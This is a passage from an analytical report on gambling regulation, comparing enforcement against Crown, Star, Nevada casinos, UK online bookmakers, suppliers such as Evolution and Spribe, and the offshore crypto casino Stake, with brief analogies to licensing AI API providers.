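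- order the board to do something or to stop doing it, with a significant penalty for disobedience
- investigate matters that the regulator specified and report on them

Crown would pay for all of it. Victoria created the post of special manager, and Stephen O'Bryan KC held it from January 2022 to June 2024, according to the Victorian Government's *Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence*.

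The new law also provided that Crown's licence would end automatically unless the VGCCC was "clearly satisfied", after the special manager's final report, that Crown was suitable again and that keeping the licence in force was in the public interest. Usually a regulator has to decide to cancel a licence and then defend that decision to everyone it hurts. The VGCCC also started preparing for a new operator to take over in case the reforms failed, and Crown paid for that work too. Both steps made the threat of losing the licence more credible than it had been under the old law.

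In the meantime Victoria gave the regulator much larger fines to work with. Crown paid the following penalties, including one from the Federal Court in a case brought by AUSTRAC, Australia's financial crime regulator:

| Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | A$80m | Disguising gambling payments on Chinese bank cards |
| November 2022 | A$120m | Letting customers gamble for too long, and in prohibited ways on machines |
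| April 2023 | A$30m | Cheque practices that raised the risk of gambling harm and money laundering |
| By March 2024 | A$20m | Underpaying casino tax |
| July 2023 | A$450m | Money laundering failures in Melbourne and Perth (Federal Court) |

In March 2024 the VGCCC decided that Crown Melbourne was suitable again. Crown had closed the Southbank account, and the special manager had found no evidence of systemic misconduct during his term. The regulator noted that Crown had not behaved like a suitable company immediately after the royal commission and had improved only later. It ordered Crown to keep reporting on its reforms.

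It is hard to judge how much of this came from the special manager, because Crown also got a new owner, a new board, stricter laws and A$700 million in penalties within about two years. Since December 2023, for instance, it has been an offence for Crown to let an Australian resident use a gambling machine without a registered account and preset limits. That rule makes anonymous play harder whoever runs the casino. Crown also knew during the period the regulator assessed that a bad report could end its business, so its conduct since the special manager left is a better test of its reforms.

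### Star: a suspended licence and an open casino

Adam Bell, a senior barrister, reviewed Star's Sydney casino for the New South Wales regulator and reported in September 2022 that Star was unfit. The New Daily (2022) reported that people appeared to have exchanged bags of cash in a camera blind spot in a room linked to a junket operator. In 2019 managers learned of a Hong Kong Jockey Club report that linked the junket operator to triads, large-scale money laundering and drug trafficking. Star also destroyed A$3.7 billion in casino chips in 2020 without telling the regulator. Bell thought managers too often asked how they could do something instead of whether they should.

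In October 2022 the regulator fined Star A$100 million, suspended the licence and put an outside manager, Nicholas Weeks, in charge. The casino stayed open under him. Queensland, where Star also has casinos, fined it another A$100 million that December.

Bell's second review, in 2024, found that Star was still unfit. Staff had falsified records of welfare checks on gamblers, for example, even though the manager was already in place. The regulator fined Star a further A$15 million and kept the licence suspended.

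In early September 2026 the regulator's chief commissioner told members of parliament that Star could get its licence back that month. Instead, the regulator extended the manager's term to June 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *The Star Sydney Stays Suspended*) because of continuing concerns about the casino (Evans, 2026, *Star Entertainment’s Sydney casino licence suspension extended until 2027*). Star's shares fell by more than 10% on the news (Mamudi, 2026, *Star Entertainment Group sees NSW licence suspension extended*).

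Queensland has been gentler still. It has repeatedly postponed its suspension of the Gold Coast casino's licence, most recently to 31 March 2027 (Evans, 2026, *The Star Gold Coast casino licence suspension extended again to March 2027*). The threat of suspension may still push a company to improve, but each postponement weakens the threat.

Star's culture had not fully changed either. The Queenslander's *‘The fire is out’ but problems remain at casino group* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Star's new chair was "horrified" at how the company treated its high rollers. The chair's reaction is reassuring, but it raises concerns about how Star operated over the previous four years.

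Star did badly under its outside manager and Crown did well under its special manager, but the two cases differ in more than the type of manager. Crown had a two-year deadline and a rich new owner, while Star's suspension had no fixed end and the company was running out of money. Star nearly entered administration, Australia's insolvency process, in April 2025, before a A$300 million rescue led by the US casino company Bally's. Star's shares fell about 97%, from A$3.80 in September 2021 to A$0.13 by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Australian casino giant hit with 183 million USD fine* (2026).

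Star's shareholders have lost nearly everything even though the casino never closed, so keeping a licence does not protect investors. But a company with little left to lose has less reason to fear revocation, just as the banks with less franchise value took more risks.

On 28 October 2026 the Federal Court ordered Star to pay A$260 million for breaking money laundering laws, in a case AUSTRAC had started in 2022. The judge said the number of breaches was immeasurable. Two Star companies have 19 months to pay (Tupikova, 2026, *The Star Hit With AUSTRAC Penalty Payable Over 19 Months*). AUSTRAC's chief, Brendan Thomas, then had to defend the penalty, and said he had never believed it would make Star collapse (Johnny K., 2026, *AUSTRAC Defends Its $260m Fine Against Star Entertainment*).

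So fines have the same problem as revocation when a company is important enough. A penalty large enough to bankrupt the company closes the casino, as cancelling its licence would, but with less planning. The VGCCC faced this problem with Crown, whose auditors would not have certified that it could stay in business without related companies' promises of financial support.

### Making managers answer for the casino

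A regulator can punish managers without closing a casino. Two former Star executives, Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin, received penalties and bans on managing companies in June 2026, almost four years after Bell's first report (Dawson, 2026, *Former Star Entertainment execs disqualified and ordered to pay penalties*). Bell made no adverse findings about the board because the directors had "little or no" idea what was going on, but treating ignorance as a defence would give directors a reason to stay uninformed.

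Nevada relies more heavily on personal licensing. The state's gambling authorities usually require any executive with significant influence over a casino to apply for approval as a "key employee", according to the Nevada chapter of *Gambling Law*. That did not stop casinos on the Las Vegas Strip from taking money from illegal bookmakers. National Law Review's *Nevada Gaming Regulators Propose AML Reforms to Regulations 5 and 25* (2026) summarises four cases from 2025:

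| Company | Fine | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Resorts World (March) | $10.5m | Let illegal bookmakers gamble millions of dollars without properly checking the source |
| MGM Resorts (April) | $8.5m | Let illegal bookmakers gamble and repay casino credit in cash |
| Wynn (May) | $5.5m | Moved money through unregistered channels and allowed betting on behalf of others |
| Caesars (November) | $7.8m | Failed for over seven years to deal with an illegal bookmaker who used several of its casinos |

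All four companies stayed in business. Nevada's economy depends on casinos more than Victoria's does, so the state was unlikely to close a large one over a few customers. The fines totalled just over $32 million, and the bookmakers had been profitable customers for years.

In February 2026 the Nevada Gaming Control Board responded by recommending new rules to the Nevada Gaming Commission, which makes the final decision. A casino would have to name the people responsible for its anti-money-laundering programme and for player development (marketing to valuable gamblers), and regulators could review and reject them. The head of compliance would need a personal licence or finding of suitability, and would have to apply within 30 days of taking the job. If an employee left over deliberate breaches of the money laundering rules, the casino would have to report it within ten business days.

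The cleverest part of the proposed Nevada rules is naming the head of player development. Marketing staff earn their living from high rollers, so they have the strongest reason to overlook a doubtful source of money, and they are often the ones who know the customer. At Crown, the warnings reached the company but did not change its decisions. Under the Nevada rules, regulators would at least know whom to question about such a decision.

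The proposal is weaker on the person who runs the money laundering checks day to day. That person would only have to register as a gaming employee, a quick process without the detailed investigation that the head of compliance would face.

The package also covers the middlemen who bring in gamblers. Companies could no longer fund a customer's gambling, and casinos would have to investigate and train independent agents. A casino could withhold an agent's pay if it could not verify where the customer's money came from. Unlike Crown's junket operators, agents would then have a reason to bring customers who can pass that check.

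A regulator can more easily carry out a threat to withdraw a manager's licence than a casino's, because the manager loses a career but the casino can hire someone else. For the same reason, the company may treat its compliance staff as expendable while the people who profited keep their jobs, so personal licensing works best when it covers those people too.

### Three small bookmakers in Britain

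On 28 August 2026 the Gambling Commission opened formal reviews of two related online bookmakers, BresBet and Bet St George, and suspended their licences without waiting for the reviews to finish. Its early enquiries had suggested failings in protecting customers from harm and preventing money laundering. The suspensions would last until the companies fixed the problems. Customers kept access to their accounts, and the Commission told the companies to treat them fairly and keep them informed (Evans, 2026, *GC suspends BresBet and Bet St George licences*).

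In September the Commission also suspended the online licence of Ken Howells, a Welsh bookmaker, over money laundering concerns (Mamudi, 2026, *Ken Howells hit with licence suspension due to AML concerns*).

Within two weeks of the first suspensions, *Why does the UK gambling industry keep shooting itself in the foot?* (Longley, 2026) referred to the "collapse" of BresBet and Bet St George. The Commission had made no final findings, and formally both could return. But a suspended bookmaker cannot take bets, whereas Star's Sydney casino has kept taking them throughout its suspension. A temporary suspension may therefore have the same effect on a small company as revocation, before anyone has proved the case against it.

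Speed matters because if a bookmaker is letting criminals launder money or vulnerable customers ruin themselves, every week of delay adds to the harm. Yet the Commission let Petfre, Betfred's online company, keep trading for two years between its assessment and its settlement. This contrast does not prove that the Commission favours large firms, because the suspected failings at the smaller companies may have been worse and the Petfre case concerned only customer protection.

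Longley also asks whether the Commission lets companies in too easily. BresBet got its licence in February 2025. Bet St George got one in December, opened in March 2026 and lost the right to trade in August, eight months after the Commission had judged it suitable. Either the entry check missed something or things went wrong very quickly, and in both cases the check was a poor prediction. However, the cases that reach the news are the bad ones, and Longley says enforcement notices may give a distorted picture of the market.

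### When is revocation a credible threat?

A critic quoted in Southbank Local News' *Royal Commission “didn’t go hard” enough on Crown* said the casino had become "too big to fail and too big to regulate". The cases fit that view fairly well, because the large casinos kept trading while the small bookmakers had to stop.

Crown provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because two inquiries in 2021 examined much of the same misconduct at the company. New South Wales stopped the Sydney casino from opening, while Victoria let the Melbourne one continue. Crown was equally large in both states and had spent A$2.2 billion on the Sydney complex, but the Sydney casino had no gamblers, no croupiers and no history of paying tax. Refusing to let a business open mostly disappoints its owners, while closing a running one hurts other people who can complain to a minister. The comparison is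 imperfect, since Crown had changed its board and begun its reforms by the time Finkelstein reported. It still suggests that other people's dependence on a company protects it, and that size alone does not.

Sydney's refusal did not last either, and Crown eventually opened its casino there. In August 2026 the regulator fined Crown Sydney and Star Sydney a combined A$2.25 million after a 16-year-old got onto their gaming floors, according to *The Star Sydney and Crown Sydney fined for underage entries* (Evans, 2026).

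Revocation can be a credible threat even against a firm that people depend on, if another company can take over quickly. The regulator can then remove the operator and keep the jobs. Finkelstein reasoned that Melbourne depended on having a casino but did not need Crown to run it. BresBet's customers could open an account with another bookmaker in minutes, so the Commission had little to worry about. Finding a new operator for the Melbourne casino would have taken months or years, because of its contracts, its lenders and its place inside a larger complex. A business that has built its software around one company's AI model could also need a long time to switch.

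Regulators can shorten that delay if they prepare for it. Victoria's 1993 agreement with Crown included a right to make Crown sublet the casino floor to a successor, but it identified the floor by a set of drawings that the casino no longer matched by 2021. Finkelstein recommended correcting this, letting a manager run the casino on the operator's behalf, and stopping lenders from seizing the equipment. The VGCCC then began its own plan for a replacement operator.

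All of this came 28 years after Crown got its licence, when the regulator already needed it. A handover plan would have been more useful as a licence condition from the first day, with regular tests. Both Crown and the regulator would then have known that Victoria could replace Crown.

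## TGP Europe and Evolution: suppliers answerable for their business customers

Crown's junket operators brought in gamblers and knew far more about them than the casino did. Online gambling has middlemen too. A player in Britain may open an account with a familiar brand, on a website that a second company runs, and play a game hosted on a third company's server. The Gambling Commission has to decide which of these companies need a licence and which are answerable for the others.

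In two recent cases the Gambling Commission penalised licensed companies, TGP Europe and Evolution, largely because they knew too little about the businesses they dealt with. An API provider has a similar problem when its customers build their own products on its model.

### Three routes to a player

In a white label arrangement, the licensed company provides the gambling under another company's brand and usually runs the website. According to the Gambling Commission's *White label partnerships*, the brand owner has something closer to a marketing agreement and needs no licence unless it provides gambling itself.

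A software supplier writes games and passes the code to online casinos, which run it on their own servers. The supplier needs a gambling software licence, and making or supplying gambling software as a business without one is a crime, according to Gambling Commission guidance. Online operators with a British licence may use only software from a licence holder, under the rules in the Commission's *Gambling software and online businesses* (2021).

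A game host keeps the game on its own server, and players reach it through a casino's website. Because the host is providing the gambling, it needs an operating licence as well. The Gambling Commission's *Remote casino game host operating licence* describes a special version for companies that already hold a software licence and never contract with players.

| Route | Who runs the gambling | Who has the contract with the player | Licences |
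|---|---|---|---|
| White label | The licensed operator | The licensed operator | Operating licence for the operator, none for the brand owner |
| Software supply | The casino | The casino | Software licence for the supplier, operating licence for the casino |
| Hosting | The host, through the casino's site | The casino | Software and host licences for the host, operating licence for the casino |

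A white label lets a brand reach British players without the Commission examining its owners. CMS notes that the licensed company is responsible for the checks instead. That company judges suitability in the regulator's place, but it earns money only if it accepts the partner.

Britain had more than 700 white-label partners in 2019–20, according to the Gambling Commission's *Raising Standards for consumers*. The Commission was already worried that companies likely to fail its suitability checks were entering the market through these partnerships. It found that some licensed companies had left their partners to deal with at-risk customers and had no live access to the records, while others could not track one person across all their brands. One customer opened 14 accounts on a single company's sites and lost £209,000 without any checks.

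The Commission's main remedy works through contracts. The Gambling Commission's *1.1.2*, a code provision that binds every licence holder, makes a company responsible for any third party it engages to carry out part of its licensed business. The contract must require the third party to behave as if the licence conditions applied to it, and to hand over the information the licence holder needs for its reports to the Commission. It must also let the licence holder end the deal promptly after a breach. The Gambling Commission's *Licensees responsibilities for third parties* warns that a company can lose its licence for failing to keep control.

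### TGP Europe and its brands

TGP Europe was an Isle of Man company that offered gambling in Britain only under other companies' brands. Many of these brands targeted customers in Asia and sponsored British football clubs.

In April 2023 the Commission announced that TGP would pay £316,250. It also warned the company and added licence conditions specifying the checks TGP had to make on partners. According to the Gambling Commission's *Gambling business TGP Europe fined £316,250* (2023), TGP had let customers keep gambling after they had triggered several safer gambling alerts and had failed to weigh the money laundering risks in its business relationships. Its checks before signing white-label agreements were also ineffective. The failings occurred at various times between April 2020 and August 2022.

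The fine puzzled at least one person, who sent the Gambling Commission a freedom of information request asking how TGP could have mistreated any customers. The requester said that TGP's sites were all "essentially dead" and that the Commission itself had said the brands were not transacting with customers. In its reply, *TGP Europe Social Responsibility Failures*, the Commission explained that TGP was responsible for the gambling whatever the brand. It listed the domain names but did not say which of them had taken bets. The Commission also did not hold figures for each brand's turnover or visitors, according to its *TGP Europe's white label licensees* (2023).

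If many of the British sites did little business, the brands probably valued the licence because it made sponsoring sports teams easier to defend. The Commission had noted in 2019–20 that white-label partners' deals with teams could bring worldwide exposure.

A second investigation found that TGP had still not checked its partners properly. The findings appear in the Gambling Commission's *TGP Europe leaves GB market following Commission investigation* (2025):

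- It had not carried out effective checks on every entity involved in owning a partner.
- It had not checked the source of the funds behind its business deals.
- It had given too little thought to money laundering, and to whether partners were breaking the law in Britain or anywhere else they operated.
- It had not effectively scrutinised information from a third party, although its own policy called for closer checks.

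Play the Game's *The root of illegal betting* reports that in 2022 the Australian media regulator found one of TGP's white-label partners in breach of Australian gambling law. The British regulator would not tell Play the Game whether anyone had alerted it to the Australian investigation.

This time the Commission told TGP to pay £3.3 million, more than ten times the earlier amount, and to make significant improvements if it wanted to keep trading. TGP gave up its licences on 15 May 2025 instead.

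#### How many sites closed

City AM put the number of TGP's sites at more than 30 and Gaming Intelligence at 29. The figures in the Commission's records are lower. TGP had 19 sites at the time of the 2023 fine, and the Commission's reply to the freedom of information request names 19 domains with white-label agreements between April 2020 and August 2022. By May 2025 the Commission's website listed 15, according to SBC News' *TGP Europe white label partners including SBOTOP and DEBET close sites* (2025), and all 15 had put up closure notices.

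So 15 sites closed. The larger figures in the press may include old addresses, since the Commission's public register lists inactive domain names under a separate status.

Thirteen of the 15 sites stopped accepting customers from 8 May, a week before the surrender. SBC News named 11 of them, and at least five (12bet, Fun88, SBOTOP, Sportsbet.io and UK-WL) had also been on the earlier list of 19. That list included the British site of Stake, a crypto casino.

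#### After the surrender

A brand that earned most of its money in Asia could lose its British website and keep most of its business. In the earlier inequality, V0 was high, so the threat of revocation was weaker. TGP's decision to leave fits this explanation, but TGP may instead have been unable to afford the penalty and the improvements. John Pierce, the Commission's head of enforcement, called the company "unwilling or unable" to meet its standards, which is consistent with both explanations.

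A company's record can still count against it after it surrenders its licence. Asked whether the government would stop TGP's owners from holding licences in future, the minister Stephanie Peacock did not promise a ban. She replied that the Commission may continue an investigation after a company leaves and refer to it if the company applies again (Peacock (2025), in *TGP Europe*).

After TGP left, the Commission sought to control the sites through the football clubs they sponsored. It wrote to Bournemouth, Fulham, Newcastle, Wolves and Burnley, whose sponsors no longer had a licensed operator behind them, and asked each club to show that people in Great Britain could not transact with the sponsor's site "by any means". Geo-blocking, which blocks users by location, would not necessarily be enough, because a player can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN). The Commission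 warned that club officers could go to prison if they promoted an unlicensed site that took British customers.

White labels remain legal. In March 2026 the government said it would work with the Commission to decide whether they needed closer monitoring (answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament). It also said it was not considering a ban on sponsorship by brands with a properly licensed partner. Four months later, the Commission's risk assessment still treated weak scrutiny of white-label partners as a money laundering risk (Evans, 2026, *Lack of white-label partnerships scrutiny is a money laundering risk, reports GC*).

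### Evolution's games on illegal sites

TGP ran the sites it answered for, but Evolution, a Swedish group that supplies casino games to online operators, got into trouble over sites that other companies ran. Its subsidiary Evolution Malta Holding has British software and host licences.

In August 2024 the Commission noticed what looked like five of Evolution's games on six websites run by two operators, neither of which had a British licence. The Commission also had information suggesting that UK consumers had visited the sites in large numbers between December 2023 and November 2024, according to the Gambling Commission's *Evolution Malta Holding Limited Public Statement* (2026). Visiting a site doesn't necessarily mean betting on it, however, and the Commission gives no figure for losses on the five games.

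The Commission notified Evolution in December 2024, about four months after it spotted the games, and does not explain the delay. Evolution confirmed that the games were genuine and immediately blocked players in Great Britain from using them on the six sites. It did the same on other websites where its games turned up, though the Commission does not say how many of these sites there were or whether British players had used them.

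The Commission opened a licence review and found breaches between April 2024 and January 2025. Evolution's money-laundering risk assessment did not adequately cover the risk from third parties, so Evolution missed that two customers were offering its games in Britain without a licence. Its procedures also lacked detail on how to check and monitor sub-licensees, the businesses allowed to offer its games. High-risk sub-licensees should have received extra scrutiny, and the Commission could not tell from the procedures which checks Evolution had made.

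The case ended in a settlement in July 2026. Evolution paid £4.75 million instead of a fine, contributed to the Commission's costs and accepted a new licence condition requiring an independent audit of the relevant policies, procedures and controls within twelve months. The audit is a sensible addition, given what Pierce described as "a significant gap between the controls on paper and their effectiveness in practice".

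In the Gambling Commission's *Evolution Malta Holding Limited to pay £4.75m* (2026), Pierce also said the failings were serious enough for the Commission to consider suspending the licence. He added that Evolution had responded quickly and that later tests had found nothing further of concern, which is presumably why the Commission did not suspend it. A suspension would have hurt the licensed casinos that used Evolution's games, though the Commission did not give that as a reason.

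Evolution (2026) published its own account eight days before the Commission's. It said that the sites had broken its terms of supply, that the operators had "actively evaded restrictions in place at the time", and that the 18-month review had found no broader pattern of unlicensed access in the UK. It had ended its dealings with both operators as soon as it discovered the problem and had since strengthened the "ring-fencing" that separates licensed from unlicensed traffic. Its chief executive, Martin Carlesund, nevertheless called the episode "not acceptable".

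The two accounts are compatible. A customer can deceive a supplier that has also done a poor job of checking, and the Commission's findings concern the checking. The Commission's later tests somewhat support the claim that there was no wider pattern, but they are weaker evidence about 2024 because they took place after Evolution had tightened its controls.

### Why Spribe received a warning and no fine

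Evolution had the right licences but did not keep track of its games. Spribe, the Estonian company that the Commission suspended in October 2025, had been hosting its games with only a software licence.

The Commission later found that this had gone on from 28 May 2021 until the day of the suspension (*Spribe OÜ*, 2026). CMS reports that Spribe blamed an oversight in its 2020 licence application. That is believable, because the fees were small compared with the risk of losing a whole market. On the scale in force until October 2026, a host with a gross gambling yield between £5.5 million and £25 million paid £12,176 to apply and £15,435 a year. Even so, the missing licence did not lead to a suspension for more than four years.

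Spribe was probably not fined because the Commission can fine a company only for breaching a licence condition. Under Gambling Commission guidance, a software licence does not cover providing gambling, so on CMS's reading Spribe had acted outside its licence without breaching a condition of it. The Commission could still consider the episode when judging Spribe's suitability. It concluded that Spribe's competence was in doubt, which is a ground for a warning or a suspension.

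Oddly, this means that Stakelogic paid £122,835 for breaking a technical condition with 16 slot games that ran a fraction of a second too fast, while Spribe paid no penalty for providing gambling without the right licence for more than four years. Prosecution was possible, but it is a slow and uncertain way to deal with a company that has cooperated and wants to correct its mistake. Parliament could close the gap by letting the Commission fine a licence holder for gambling activity outside its licence.

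The suspension may have cost Spribe more than a fine would have. After the Commission lifted it in March 2026, Spribe could supply software in Britain but still could not host games there, because its application for a host licence was pending. It could trade elsewhere, since it held licences in Malta, Gibraltar, the Netherlands, Sweden and Ontario (SBC News, 2025).

The Commission suspended Spribe but not Evolution. When the Commission had to decide, Evolution had already blocked the games, whereas every game Spribe hosted in Britain was a new breach until it stopped or got another licence. Hosting also made the suspension effective, because the Commission could remove the games from every British site that relied on Spribe's servers by telling one company to switch them off.

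### What a supplier has to know

Together, these cases mean that a supplier must know who its business customers are and where its product appears, and must be able to cut off access to it. Evolution could cut off access to its games, but the Commission had to tell it where they were.

In January 2025, a month after contacting Evolution, the Commission warned suppliers that their games were appearing on illegal sites. It had found third-party resellers passing games to the illegal market, often in breach of their contracts, and said that licence holders may have been negligent in allowing it. DLA Piper's *Software enabling illegal gambling* (2025) adds that the suppliers were putting their own licences at risk. A supplier therefore has to track where its games go after they reach its direct customers.

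The Commission now asks suppliers whether they know every site on which their games appear and whether they check periodically. It has also worked with software companies to block access to popular games that seemed to be available on illegal sites, according to Harris Hagan's account of a speech by Andrew Rhodes, the Commission's chief executive at the time.

#### When the customer lies

Evolution's defence raises the hardest question about the duty, which is how far a supplier should be responsible for a customer that sets out to deceive it. The Commission's rules differ on this.

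The hosting condition is the strictest. Under the Gambling Commission's *3.1.3*, a host "must ensure" that everyone who uses its games in Great Britain has a contract with a licensed operator. The condition makes no exception for a host whose customer has lied. Read literally, it would be breached by a single unlicensed site, however careful the host had been.

The rule for software licences is much weaker. According to the Commission's 2021 guidance, it requires a supplier to state in its contracts that British players may reach the games only through a licensed operator. Evolution says the six sites broke its terms of supply, so a contractual ban alone did not keep the games out of Britain.

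The same guidance suggests a standard of reasonable care. The Commission accepts that technology for locating players is not wholly effective and that some suppliers will never see where a player is. In that case, the supplier has to understand its customer's business better. In a passage about companies that take players from countries where gambling may be illegal, the Commission says it looks for "due care" and will not accept "wilful ignorance".

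The Commission's treatment of Evolution came closest to the care standard. It relied on the licence conditions about money laundering and did not cite the hosting condition. Most of its findings concern what Evolution had failed to assess, write down or check. But it also judged the result, finding that Evolution's controls were "not effective" in keeping the games to licensed operators. The case therefore doesn't show how the Commission would treat a supplier that had made thorough checks and was fooled anyway.

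There are good reasons to be strict. Unlike the operators that deceived it, Evolution had a British licence to lose. The Commission also found that Evolution had gained financially from the breaches, and a supplier that profits from illegal play has a weak incentive to look for it. Proving carelessness also takes time, and the review of Evolution lasted about 18 months.

The main argument against strict liability is that it can punish suppliers for searching. If every appearance of a game on an illegal site is a breach, a supplier that searches well will produce evidence against itself of breaches it might otherwise never have heard about. Rhodes added to that worry when he said that the Commission "may well immediately suspend" a company in which it detected illegal activity, as reported in Focus Gaming News' *British Gambling Commission blocks 264 illegal gambling websites*. The Commission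 does give credit for cooperation and for admitting failings early, but a reduced fine gives a supplier little reason to uncover the breach it would be fined for.

A duty that concentrates on how long a game stays on an illegal site would avoid much of this difficulty. Suppose a supplier searches for its games every T days, and each search has a probability d of finding a given illegal site. If the site can appear at any point between two searches, the average time before the supplier finds it is

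T/2 + T(1 − d)/d

The first term is the average wait for the first search, and the second is the time lost to searches that miss. With a search every 30 days and a 50% chance of success each time, the average time to find the site is 15 + 30 = 45 days. If the operator hides the site so well that each search has a 10% chance of finding it, the average rises to 285 days. Searching weekly would reduce that to about 67 days, with the same 10% chance per search.

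These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that searches are independent, which is too generous if an operator has found a trick that works every time. The formula still helps to show what a deceived supplier can control. The supplier cannot guarantee that its games will never appear on an illegal site, but it can decide how often to search and how quickly to act. The Commission could write a licence condition that sets a minimum frequency for searches and a deadline for cutting off any illegal site they find. It could then fine a supplier for missing either requirement, and a supplier that met both would have no reason to fear what its searches found.

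Some suppliers can cut off a site more easily than others. A host can refuse all requests from an operator, which works even when players use VPNs to get round a location block. A supplier that has handed over its code can cancel the contract but has no server to switch off, so an operator that was already breaking the contract may keep running its copy.

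## Stake: crypto casinos outside the licensing country

Stake is an online casino and bookmaker that takes cryptocurrency and says it has more than 44 million customers, according to *Stake Shut Out Of Ireland After Gambling Regulator Intervention* (2026). It has owners, staff and servers, and its gambling licence comes from the Caribbean island of Curaçao. Stake never held its own British licence, so the Gambling Commission has no Stake licence to suspend if British customers reach the site. A country that licensed AI models would have the same problem with an API provider that sold access from abroad.

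### How a crypto casino works

A customer opens an account and receives an address on a blockchain, a public ledger of payments. The customer sends bitcoin or another cryptocurrency to that address, the casino credits the account, and withdrawals go the other way. No bank or card company handles the deposit, so none can refuse it. But most customers first have to buy the cryptocurrency, usually from an exchange that takes bank payments and checks identities, which makes the exchange a possible point of control.

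Many crypto casinos, including Stake for its in-house games, let customers check that nobody tampered with a bet:

1. The casino picks a secret number and publishes a hash of it, which is a code that anyone can compute from the number but nobody can work backwards.
2. The customer adds a number of their own.
3. A fixed formula turns the two numbers into the result of the bet.
4. The casino later reveals its number, and the customer recomputes the hash and the result. If the casino had swapped its number after seeing the customer's, the hash would not match.

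Casinos call this "provably fair", and it rules out one kind of cheating. It doesn't ensure that the casino will pay winnings, that the customer is an adult or that the money is clean, which is what licence conditions mostly deal with.

Stake controls its service as fully as Betfred does. It holds customers' money, can close accounts and can block whole countries. Betting software with no operator, such as Augur, is much harder to regulate.

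### The Curaçao licence

For about thirty years, Curaçao let a handful of private companies sell sub-licences to online casinos. The company that judged an applicant's fitness earned money only if it approved the application, as with a British white label. The National Ordinance on Games of Chance ended this arrangement in December 2024, and casinos now apply to a public regulator, the Curaçao Gaming Authority.

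Stake's application raised an early question about how well the new system works. Curaçao Chronicle's *Stake Received Curaçao License Despite Regulator’s Questions About Who Really Owned Company* summarised in September 2026 an investigation by the news organisation Follow the Money, which had obtained confidential regulatory records. The listed owner of Medium Rare NV, the company behind Stake, was Mladen Vuckovic, its publicly known chief executive. The application did not name Ed Craven and Bijan Tehrani, the Australians widely known as Stake's founders. Officials questioned whether Vuckovic was the sole owner after they found loans and payments worth tens and sometimes hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the investigation, the regulator granted the licence without resolving those questions.

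A founder doesn't have to be an owner, so the missing names alone prove nothing. Granting a licence while the ownership is in doubt is more worrying. Curaçao has less reason than Britain to be strict because it collects the licence fees while most of the customers live elsewhere.

### Stake's British site

Stake came to Britain in 2021 through a white-label deal with TGP Europe (SBC News, 2025). CMS's *From Stake to TGP* explains that the Commission maintained that overseas gambling companies sponsoring British teams should hold a British licence, but would not grant one purely for advertising. Companies that only wanted to reach television viewers in their home markets therefore had to offer gambling to people in Britain as well. A white-label deal let them do so under another company's licence.

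The arrangement ended over a social media video that carried Stake's logo and featured an adult actress outside Nottingham Trent University. The Commission opened an investigation and met TGP. According to the Gambling Commission's *Consumer information notice* (2025), published on 12 February, TGP said it would stop taking new registrations immediately, remove the links from Stake's main website and close the British site by 11 March. SBC News describes this as an order from the Commission. In either case, the Commission had leverage because it could take away TGP's licence.

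It then warned Everton, whose shirts carried Stake's name, much as it warned other clubs after TGP left. Everton kept the deal and replied that people in Britain could no longer use Stake's platform. CMS thinks that is a good answer, because a company that properly blocks British customers does not need a British licence and can lawfully sponsor a club.

The threat to Everton may have done more to keep Stake out of Britain than the closure of its British site. Taking British bets would have exposed the club's officers to prosecution and put the sponsorship at risk. Closing the small British site left Stake's worldwide advertising in place. In 2026 the government consulted on banning sponsorship by unlicensed gambling companies, which would take away that advertising too.

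### Enforcement without a licence

When the Commission cannot suspend a licence, it has to write to the operator or act on the companies around it. The results appear in the Gambling Commission's *Activity to tackle unlicensed gambling and outcomes*. These are the totals for April to September 2026:

| What the Commission did | Number | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Referred web addresses to search engines | 7,824,932 | 3,038,969 removed |
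| Referred whole websites to search engines | 2,201 | 1,615 removed |
| Referred sites to registrars or hosts | 476 | 21 removed or suspended |
| Sent cease-and-desist letters to illegal operators | 763 | 52 sites geo-blocked by the operator |
| Sent cease-and-desist letters to advertisers and affiliates | 242 | 31 sites or adverts removed |
| Sent cease-and-desist letters to payment companies | 0 | 0 payment services disrupted |
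| Opened criminal investigations | 4 | 0 prosecutions |

A cease-and-desist letter tells an operator to stop serving British customers under threat of prosecution, which owners who live abroad may not take very seriously. In the year to March 2026 the Commission recorded about one geo-block for every two letters it sent (228 for 494). In the next six months it recorded one for every fifteen letters. Some of the newer letters may not have taken effect yet, but geo-blocks fell from 108 in April to June 2025 to 25 in July to September 2026, even though the Commission sent more letters. Geo-blocks may have fallen because the operators most willing to leave had already left.

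Many of the registrars that sell domain names and the hosts that rent out servers are abroad, and few of the referrals produced a result. The Commission will soon be able to ask a court to suspend domain names and IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet. Parliament granted these powers in April 2026, but they were still not in force in November (Fung, 2026, *Illegal Gambling Taskforce*). A court order should carry more weight than a request, at least with companies that have business in Britain.

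Payments are probably a better target than domain names, because an illegal casino can replace a domain name far more easily than a way of getting paid. In January 2026 the government set up a taskforce that includes Visa, Mastercard, Google and TikTok, and one of its three aims is to reduce payments to illegal operators. The Commission recorded no disruptions of payment services in the six months to September and only two in the year before.

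*Gambling Commission Targets Illegal Operators' Funds* (2026) reports that the Commission said in November it would target illegal operators' payments and assets, and that it had referred more than £40 million in suspected criminal funds for freezing since January. Referred funds are not necessarily frozen, but the amount is more informative than a count of letters. For casinos like Stake, the Commission would also need help from cryptocurrency exchanges.

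The Commission now has more money for this work. Halvorsen (2026), in *UKGC*, reports that the government committed £26 million over three years and that the first £7 million arrived in the spring. Sarah Gardner, the Commission's acting chief executive, said in October, "We know we will never shut down every illegal website," and described the aim as preventing illegal gambling "at scale".

#### What a removed address measures

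The Commission referred 7,677,211 of the 7.8 million addresses between July and September 2026, compared with fewer than 400,000 in the whole of the previous year. This increase alone does not show that illegal gambling was badly hurt.

But each address is one page, and a website can have thousands. Between the two quarters, the number of websites referred rose fivefold, from 366 to 1,835, while the number of addresses rose 52-fold. The average rose from roughly 400 addresses per website to 4,200, so much of the increase in addresses reflects how many pages the Commission listed for each site.

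Even the number of websites removed is a poor measure of gambling. A removed site may have had no customers, and a busy one may reappear under a new name within days. Regular players can reach a site through a saved address or a chat group link without using a search engine. The count also goes up when the Commission hires more staff, whatever happens to the market.

Time or money spent on illegal sites would be a better measure. The Gambling Commission estimates the time by running automated Google searches for illegal sites and buying traffic estimates for the ones it finds (*Illegal Gambling website identification tool*). Its own enforcement could distort this measure. If Google removes a site before the tool finds it, the estimate may leave out people who still gamble there.

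### How large is the illegal market?

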